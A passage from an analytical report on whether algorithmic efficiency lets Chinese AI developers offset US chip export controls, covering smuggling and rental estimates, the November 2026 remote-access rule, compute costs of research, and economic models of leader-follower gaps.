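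DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow links are the most convincing case of induced innovation in Hicks's sense, but they mainly recovered what the controls had taken away. The more general advances mostly came from companies with plenty of chips. Google and its DeepMind lab produced the Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts language model and the Chinchilla rule, and OpenAI showed a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. FlashAttention is a partial exception because the work was led by Stanford researchers, who had far less compute than a large company. Companies with plenty of compute also have a financial motive to improve efficiency, since saving 10 percent of a bill of billions of dollars pays for many engineers.

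This makes it hard to identify the *extra* research that a shortage causes. A constrained lab's published methods show what it did, not what it would have done with more chips. The shortage also limits its experiments. On present evidence, scarcity changes what Chinese labs work on, and probably makes them more willing to build and publish efficient models. It is unproven that they find more efficiency gains in total than they would have with unrestricted chips, and the history of the largest gains gives some reason to doubt it.

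### Efficiency research alongside rented and smuggled chips

Whatever effect chip shortages had on efficiency research, they did not stop Chinese developers from seeking restricted compute. In 2023 Washington barred Chinese firms from ordering Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates, and many then turned to renting computing power abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, as a result, demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers.

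Renting was widely thought to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, had once advised that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been prohibited since October 2023. Renting counts as evasion here whether or not it was legal, but a company that believed it was legal took much less risk than one that bought from smugglers.

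The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, but Hindustan Times, which reported the estimate, doesn't explain the institute's method. Other estimates are similar but have wide margins. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Documented cases of diverted or missing chips account for nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made at home.

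The two estimates of the smuggled share, a third and a fifth, are closer than they look, because Epoch AI's estimate seems to leave out rented compute. Its figures imply a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, made up of legal purchases, domestic chips and smuggled chips. Removing rented compute from the Institute for Progress total as well raises the smuggled share from a fifth to about a quarter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts rented chips, estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

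Estimates of chip smuggling rely heavily on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs offices can also classify the same shipment differently. For 2024, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Because the estimates use such different methods, they can't be combined to calculate a growth rate.

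But smuggling and renting on this scale took place in the same years that Chinese labs became known for efficiency. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, from the summer of 2025, reports both a "relentless focus on efficiency" and the arrival of $1 billion worth of banned chips since April. Moonshot had just released its Kimi K2 model and acknowledged within days that the service was very slow. The company had trained the model efficiently but lacked the chips to serve it. Mint adds that releasing models openly partly gets around this problem, because foreign companies with better chips can then host them.

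Efficiency may still have reduced evasion. Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese developers would have smuggled if their algorithms had been worse. The rise in black-market chip prices described earlier suggests that any reduction was small.

Given these shares, if China lost all its rented compute and the loss fell evenly, developers would need an efficiency gain of about 1.3× to make up for it. At the common estimate of 3× a year, algorithms improve by that much in three months. If China lost the smuggled chips too, developers would need a gain of about 1.8×, or six months of progress. These gains are modest, which is the strongest argument that efficiency could fill the gap.

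But most of that progress would have happened anyway, so a developer that uses three months of it to make up for lost chips ends up three months behind where it would have been. It avoids the delay only if the shortage itself speeds up its research, which is unproven. The loss would also vary between developers. A lab that rents most of its training compute might need a four- or fivefold efficiency gain, while a company with its own data centres might need almost none.

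### The November 2026 rule

Washington has since made renting chips much harder, which is close to a test of whether efficiency research can replace them. If it can, developers should mostly keep to their schedules and rely on better algorithms, rather than expect delays and look for chips elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. The bureau decides licence applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and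 social media run.

The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If an H100 does about as much training work per hour as an H800, 750 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in around five months, while pre-training V4-Pro would take more than a year. A developer below the threshold can therefore still train a model of V3's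 size, slowly, and better algorithms would let it achieve more without crossing the threshold.

The rule largely does not cover data centres inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out in May that the bureau has few means of restricting remote access to them, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export.

### What Chinese developers expect

The most detailed report is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November that cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new restrictions could delay the release until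 the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a source, Moonshot expects the six months between releases to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access, and thinks capacity within China could not make up the shortfall. The source estimated that K4 could slip to the middle of 2027.

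Moonshot does efficiency research and credits K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture, but it still expects the loss of rented chips to set it back half a year or more. It has reportedly responded by stepping up efforts to rent compute in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Zhipu is a partial counterexample. In the week of the Reuters report, it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is accurate, efficiency has already replaced a good deal of compute. But Zhipu plans to give GLM-5.5 about 3 trillion parameters, so it evidently sees the new design as a way to get more from a large model too.

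Among the larger companies, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates, Hindustan Times reported. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. These statements carry more weight than anonymous forecasts because executives of listed companies answer to investors for what they say, though they also have some incentive to blame Washington for slow progress.

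Optimistic Chinese commentators put most of their hope in domestic chips. The state-run Global Times quoted telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap with the best American models "could persist for quite some time". He expects China to keep pace in making AI cheap and widely available, and thinks cost pressure will keep companies optimizing domestic hardware and software. He is predicting induced innovation, but below the frontier of capability. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told AFP that the chip rules and the distillation crackdown together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, and that they had made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. He had earlier written a widely shared post about the industry's "darkest hour", which was later taken down.

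China's domestic chips may arrive too late to help with the next models. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

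Some firms may also find new ways to get restricted compute. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. When Washington closed one route in 2023, developers moved to another, and early reports suggest they are reacting the same way this time. So far, these companies have found it easier to switch to another source of chips than to replace chips with research.

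### Why the result is not yet clear

The rule had been in force for only two weeks when VOA published its account on 3 December, and much of the rented compute was probably still running. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and guidance from the bureau on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. The reported delays are therefore mostly forecasts of what will happen if access to the chips ends, and the bureau could still grant licences.

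Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and that many H200s are said to be waiting in Hong Kong. If those companies stay on schedule in 2027, their success will be weak evidence that better algorithms made up for lost compute.

The timing of the distillation crackdown makes the causes harder to separate. GLM-5.5 was behind schedule almost as soon as the chip rule took effect, too early for the rule to explain most of the delay. Chan told VOA that the crackdown would affect intermediate releases sooner, since developers use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, while limits on remote access would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, a delay to a minor update is weak evidence of the chip rule's effect, and a delay to a flagship is stronger evidence.

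Research also takes time. In the study of the 2007 controls, the share of affected firms doing research rose over the first two years. An algorithm invented in response to the November rule is unlikely to have appeared by December. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be more informative. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a much stronger model early in 2027, efficiency will have replaced rented compute at a company thought to be among the most exposed. A mid-year release would match the forecast, but it would be evidence against substitution only if Moonshot had lost those chips by then.

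## How much compute it takes to find better algorithms

A chip shortage cuts *experiment compute*, the compute a developer spends on testing ideas, because researchers learn whether a method works by training models with it. Moonshot's researchers can therefore make up for lost chips only if they can find better methods on the chips they have left. People who argue from DeepSeek's success assume this is possible.

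### Why a gain can be invisible in a small run

Researchers can't reliably predict from theory alone whether a change to a network will make it train more efficiently, so they have to test it. They start with small models because those take less compute to train, but the results are misleading when the gain depends on scale.

Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at the size where a lab tests it, but its relative efficiency rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does in Gundlach and colleagues' curves. A lab that tests the design only at that size will discard it, even though it would be nearly 7 times as efficient as the old one at a thousand times the compute (0.5 × 2.4³).

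Small runs don't reveal some algorithmic gains because they don't have the problem that the new algorithm solves. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that attention needs. It seemed to offer little at first because early tests mainly used small models, which had memory to spare. Larger models such as Google's PaLM later used it, as Epoch AI recounts in its essay on the University of Chicago review.

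Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. In the example above, a lab that tested three small sizes instead of one would see the disadvantage shrinking. Davidson also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world has enough compute for fewer and fewer runs at the size of the largest models. Henry Josephson, who wrote the essay, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains and far more than most outsiders have. He thus concedes that labs don't need frontier-sized runs to find good ideas. On this view, a constrained developer needs a few hundred good chips for each serious test, and enough chips to run many tests.

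### What known innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first systematic estimate of how much compute it takes to find better algorithms. He examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. He also recorded hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

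The table gives some of his estimates. The last column converts them at the peak speed he assumes for an H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which real training does not reach.

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in trillion operations per second | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 2.5 hours |
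| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 11 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention on a GPU | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 7 days |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training data structures over many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs about 50 H100s |

Like ZeRO, nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop. They produce mathematically the same result as an older method but run faster or use less memory, so developers can check them without training a whole model. But the tests can still require many chips at once, and a developer with a single server could not run them at the size where the innovations matter.

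The compute used to find each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding nine innovations that used almost no operations. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. The computing performance a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as getting cheaper computing.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, 256 times the eight-chip limit.

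This is the best evidence for the second premise, and the Transformer makes it stronger. The Transformer, the invention with the largest estimated gain, took less compute than one modern chip can perform in a day. In its first paper, it used about 1/23 as much compute as its best rival. Much of its advantage appears only at larger scales, but researchers could see enough of it on eight GPUs in 2017 to know it was promising.

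The estimates are too low in one respect, though, because they cover only published experiments. A lab that tries forty ideas and publishes one has used compute on all forty. The estimates also leave out later work that confirmed an idea at scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, so a cap that blocks half the list could block much more or much less than half of the gain. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would presumably adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and leaving their chips running longer.

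If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. That is close to the November 2026 rule's threshold of roughly 750 H100s. A cluster just under the threshold could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two weeks at peak speed, so it could still handle one such project at a time. A lab that tests dozens of ideas in parallel would need much more compute.

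### How much of AI companies' compute goes to experiments

AI companies behave as if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Final training runs took only about 10 percent of its research and development compute. This is hard to reconcile with Heim and Huang's statement that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment, unless OpenAI was unusual that year.

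Two Chinese companies with limited compute, MiniMax and Zhipu, published their accounts when they listed their shares. Both also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a good team could find efficiency gains without much testing, these companies would have the strongest reason to cut back on it. They still spend money on experiments, even though they can also learn from what larger labs have already found.

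However, Denain and Wu's "experiments" include generating synthetic data and training models that a company never releases. Only part of the 90 percent at OpenAI went to the search for better algorithms, and no company publishes that share.

Even so, the ratio limits how much compute an efficient final run can save. If that run takes 10 percent of research compute, a method that halves the compute it needs saves 5 percent of the total, unless the method also reduces the compute needed for experiments. DeepSeek has not published its ratio. If it matched OpenAI's, the work behind V3 would have taken about 28 million chip-hours, enough to run the final run's 2,048 chips for nineteen months.

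### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

A lab short of chips might hire more people to choose its experiments more carefully. Whether that works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute, the same measure applied earlier to dishwashing machines and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

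Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants done. If K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without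 extra experiments.

The two answers come from the same spending data but use different prices for compute. Over the decade, companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. The first calculation uses the price of an operation, which fell relative to wages. Companies were shifting their spending toward compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for researchers' labor. The second calculation uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because full training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

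The table shows how the difference would affect a lab that loses three-quarters of its research compute or, in the near-zero case, three-quarters of its experiments. The calculation is this report's own and gives researchers and compute equal weight at the start.

| σ | Research effort with the same staff | Staff needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 58 percent | 2.1 times as many |
| 1 | 50 percent | 4 times as many |
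| 0.5 | 40 percent | No number is enough |
| 0 | 25 percent | No number is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, a company with plenty of money and access to good engineers could make up for a severe compute shortage by hiring more of them. If it is zero, hiring would not help, and the company's researchers would have to wait for more chips.

Read literally, the experiment-count version also implies that a constrained lab could keep finding improvements if it gave up training frontier-scale models. If it cuts its final training run by three-quarters as well, it can run as many experiments as before relative to the size of its own models. But the improvements would be for smaller models, and the lab could miss gains that appear only in larger ones. A better algorithm doesn't remove this tradeoff, because a general efficiency gain raises the effective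 compute of experiments and of the final run by the same factor.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 put experiments at nine times the final training runs, presumably because the two sources draw the line between research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not harm the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the near-zero result comes from an input that Whitfill and Wu fixed by assumption and acknowledge could be "badly wrong".

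The higher estimate also has a problem. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the result about the same, but it didn't. The data can't show which of the two is right, because it covers four companies and most of the variation comes from the growth of training runs. A lab could settle much of the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive, and no lab has published such a trial.

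It is also unclear whether constrained labs have researchers to spare. According to Epoch AI, junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute probably also have the best people.

### Progress when compute grows more slowly

Several recent models work out what a shortage would do to algorithmic progress over the years, and their results depend mostly on what they assume about experiments. The bluntest comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, who assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute, A grows at a rate proportional to

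E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much more a lab discovers with more experiments, and β measures how much harder discoveries get as the easy ones run out. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A must be λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too.

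They apply this to the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI projects that spending on compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays systems that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for systems that succeed 80 percent of the time.

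In the model, a developer that permanently has less compute also ends up with less efficient algorithms. On the steady path, algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to experiment compute E raised to the power λ/β. If that ratio is 1, a lab with a quarter of a rival's experiment compute and a quarter of its training compute ends up with algorithms a quarter as efficient, so its effective compute is one-sixteenth of the rival's. This holds only if the lab has to discover everything itself, and real labs can copy.

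Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but the assumption that experiments alone drive discovery remains untested. In a version of the theory where human researchers also contribute, growth in staff offsets part of a compute slowdown.

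*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, uses a broader measure of research effort. It combines human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. The paper then examines whether better models could speed up research on their successors enough to keep progress accelerating with no further growth in people or compute.

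The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks. On past data, each additional unit of growth in research effort has produced one unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency, which has added about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, each new point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise in the index, or about 9 percent per point. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. By this rough calculation, a developer whose compute stopped growing would keep improving its models, but more and more slowly.

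The same paper raises the possibility that past innovations suit large runs because labs were scaling up and looked for methods that would help. A developer that expected to be short of chips for years might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett makes a similar conjecture. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found, and the single-digit gains measured at small scale so far are not very encouraging.

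Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds both human labour and compute fixed, and is more optimistic about progress without more chips. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks. Better models can take over more tasks, and more efficient models do more work per chip on the tasks they already do. Progress accelerates only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that the 49 percent is not a probability.

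His model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. He acknowledges that it leaves out the compute used for experiments, which may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. His 49 percent figure therefore assumes that testing ideas takes no compute, which is nearly the opposite of the situation facing a developer short of chips.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents might loosen the constraint if they choose and design experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. If σ is well above one, labs could also substitute large numbers of agents for the experiment compute they lack.

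But agents run on the same scarce chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A constrained lab would have to take compute for agents from its experiments or its users. In Tadepalli's model, a lab with a quarter of the chips and equally good AI models has a quarter as much automated labour.

Agents also seem to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR had an agent speed up nanoGPT training and compared its costs with those of human contributors, who spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent of improvement. The agent's first gains were cheap, but its progress nearly stopped after METR had spent a few thousand dollars on running it and on GPUs for its experiments. This was a single run on a small model, and newer agents may do better. Even an agent like this one would be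 useful to a lab with little compute, because it finds the easy improvements for the price of a few days of an engineer's time.

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that agents were not yet speeding up research dramatically but probably would in the next few years. If they do, they could widen the capability gap between developers even if the compute gap stays the same, because frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. A developer with limited compute would have fewer agents and, if the leaders keep their strongest models private, weaker ones.

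## Relative position when every developer gets the better algorithm

Discovering an algorithm may take a lot of compute, but copying a published one takes little, so a developer with limited compute can have better algorithms than its own experiments would produce. But its rivals can read the same papers. The fourth premise of the argument from DeepSeek is that compute-rich developers gain less from a shared improvement. If they gain just as much, the constrained developer builds better models every year but keeps the same rank.

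### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of who benefits, adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). Tucker and colleagues examined the idea that methods that learn from less data would expose data-rich companies to more competition. They found it only partly right, because the large companies would use the better methods too.

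In the compute version, a developer spends i dollars on training. The price performance of hardware, f_h, turns the money into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, which is the access effect. The performance that a given budget can achieve also rises, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift in the curve of performance against spending, so an improvement that produces one also produces the other, except where the curve has gone flat. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

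Export controls enter this model through f_h. A developer that pays smugglers' prices gets fewer operations per dollar, and one that cannot buy more chips at any price can run only a limited number of operations.

Pilz and colleagues describe three types of actor: large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors, who invest significantly but do not try to advance it; and compute-limited actors, who are individuals, academics and small groups. Suppose a model gains some useful ability once its performance passes a threshold. The large investors reach that threshold first. Further efficiency gains allow secondary actors, and later individuals, to train such a model, but by then the large investors have moved well beyond the threshold.

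Companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot fit none of these types exactly, since they aim for the frontier with a secondary actor's compute, but the model's main result still applies to them. Tucker and colleagues represent a general efficiency gain as a function g that makes d units of an input work like g(d) units, with g(d) greater than d. If g rises with d and all developers use the same algorithms, whoever had more of the input before the improvement still has more effective input afterwards.

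That condition is one of three simplifying assumptions in the 2023 paper. Pilz and colleagues assume that:

- spending stays constant;
- everyone has equal access to improvements;
- developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves.

They then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Leaders also keep some of their best methods secret. Both widen the gap. Dropping the last assumption narrows it, because smaller developers can pay to use a stronger model, download one its maker has released, or steal one.

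### A tenfold gap, worked through

The table compares a developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP to one that trains with 10²⁵. It gives each developer's effective compute, meaning the FLOP the old method would need to get the same result, after different kinds of algorithmic improvement.

| Improvement | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Both gain 3× | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
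| Both gain, and the gain grows with scale | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12.9 |
| Both receive a head start worth 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 |
| Only the smaller developer gains 3× | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |

A threefold gain for both gives the smaller developer a much better model and leaves the ratio at ten.

In the scale-dependent case, the gain grows as C^0.1, where C is the compute the old method would have needed. N units of compute under the new method then do the work of C = N × kC^0.1 units under the old one, for some constant k. Solving for C gives (kN)^(1/0.9), so a tenfold difference in N becomes a difference of 10^(1/0.9), or about 12.9-fold, in C. An exponent of 0.1 is mild compared with the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the Transformer and the LSTM, under which the same tenfold gap would become about 24-fold.

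The head start comes from Tucker and colleagues' second model of efficiency, which adds a fixed amount to everyone's data. They had in mind methods that reuse data from one task on another. A publicly released model similarly helps developers who build on it, because it spares each of them roughly the same amount of training, which matters more to those with less compute. But a company that already has a stronger model gains nothing from the release, so the actual ratio could fall below 5.5.

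To erase the gap entirely, the smaller developer would need a tenfold gain that the larger one cannot use.

### When an unchanged ratio still changes the lead

A tenfold lead in effective compute can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on what effective compute is worth. If the follower has x and the leader has 10x, the gap in value between them is V(10x) − V(x). The quantity R from the earlier derivation measures how quickly the value of extra effective compute falls. As x grows, the gap widens if R is below one and shrinks if R is above one. The table starts from a leader with 1,000 units and a follower with 100, then triples both.

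| What effective compute is worth, V(x) | R | Leader's advantage before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.5 | 21.6 | 37.5 |
| log x | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 − 100/x | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| x up to a target of 200, nothing beyond it | 0 below the target | 100 | 0 |

The same condition therefore decides both whether better algorithms make a chip more valuable and whether they widen the leader's advantage. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) makes the optimistic American case with an analogy: if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times farther on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. This is right only if people would then want to drive more than ten times as far. The paper also disputes the idea that scarcity helps developers, noting that nobody claims Meta or OpenAI would do better if they gave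 up 90 percent of their chips. That argument does not depend on how demand responds.

### What could favour the constrained developer

Followers benefit most when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by training a bigger one. Pilz and colleagues add that a ceiling can be practical rather than technical. A device that has to recognize twenty voice commands does not benefit from a model that also understands rare words. Once leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them, while the access effect keeps helping everyone else. Rapidly diminishing returns help followers in a similar way, even without a hard limit.

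Some apparent performance ceilings are not real. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system that succeeds 99 percent of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first failure, while one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time completes 999. For software agents, which carry out long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the result, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be worth more than all the earlier progress. A leading developer can also keep its customers after rivals catch up if its products are inconvenient to leave, and it can run many more copies of an equally good model.

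Workarounds for restricted chips, such as DeepSeek's for the H800, also narrow the gap, because a company with H100s has no lost performance to recover, but they don't make up for having fewer chips.

The constrained developer might also find a method and keep it secret. A threefold efficiency gain would then cut a tenfold gap in effective compute to about 3.3-fold until someone else found or leaked the method. Export controls don't prevent this. Still, DeepSeek published the best-known Chinese innovations of recent years, including its compressed attention and its GRPO method for reinforcement learning.

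### What favours the compute-rich developer

Leading American companies have become much more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it released almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that, apart from leaks and independent rediscovery, algorithmic advances now spread mainly when employees change jobs. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than outside customers pay.

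The leading developers keep some of their methods secret. Outsiders cannot compare those methods, which makes it hard to know how efficient the leaders are. A Chinese laboratory that seems to have overtaken them in efficiency may only have overtaken what they have published.

Larger experiment budgets give the leaders more chances to find such methods, and the leaders also gain more from each one because the methods help more at larger scale. AI agents that do research could widen the lead further, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in 2023.

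The leaders may also earn more from the same performance. If a better model raises user engagement by 5 percent, the company with the most users earns the most from it, as Tucker and colleagues point out. It can then spend the extra revenue on chips.

The advantages of having more compute accumulate, while the constrained developer's mostly do not. A larger experiment budget produces new methods every year, but a workaround for slow links is a one-time gain, and a secret method stops being an advantage once competitors learn it.

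### Publication as a transfer to rivals

A constrained developer that publishes an efficient method gives up the only kind of gain that would bring it closer to the leaders. In the table, the ratio returns from 3.3 to 10 as soon as the larger developer adopts the method.

Algorithmic knowledge currently passes more openly from Chinese developers to American ones than the other way. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, while the leading American ones are closed. American engineers can read DeepSeek's papers, run its models and copy its code. Chinese engineers have to infer what OpenAI or Anthropic did from hints, rumours and the behaviour of the finished product.

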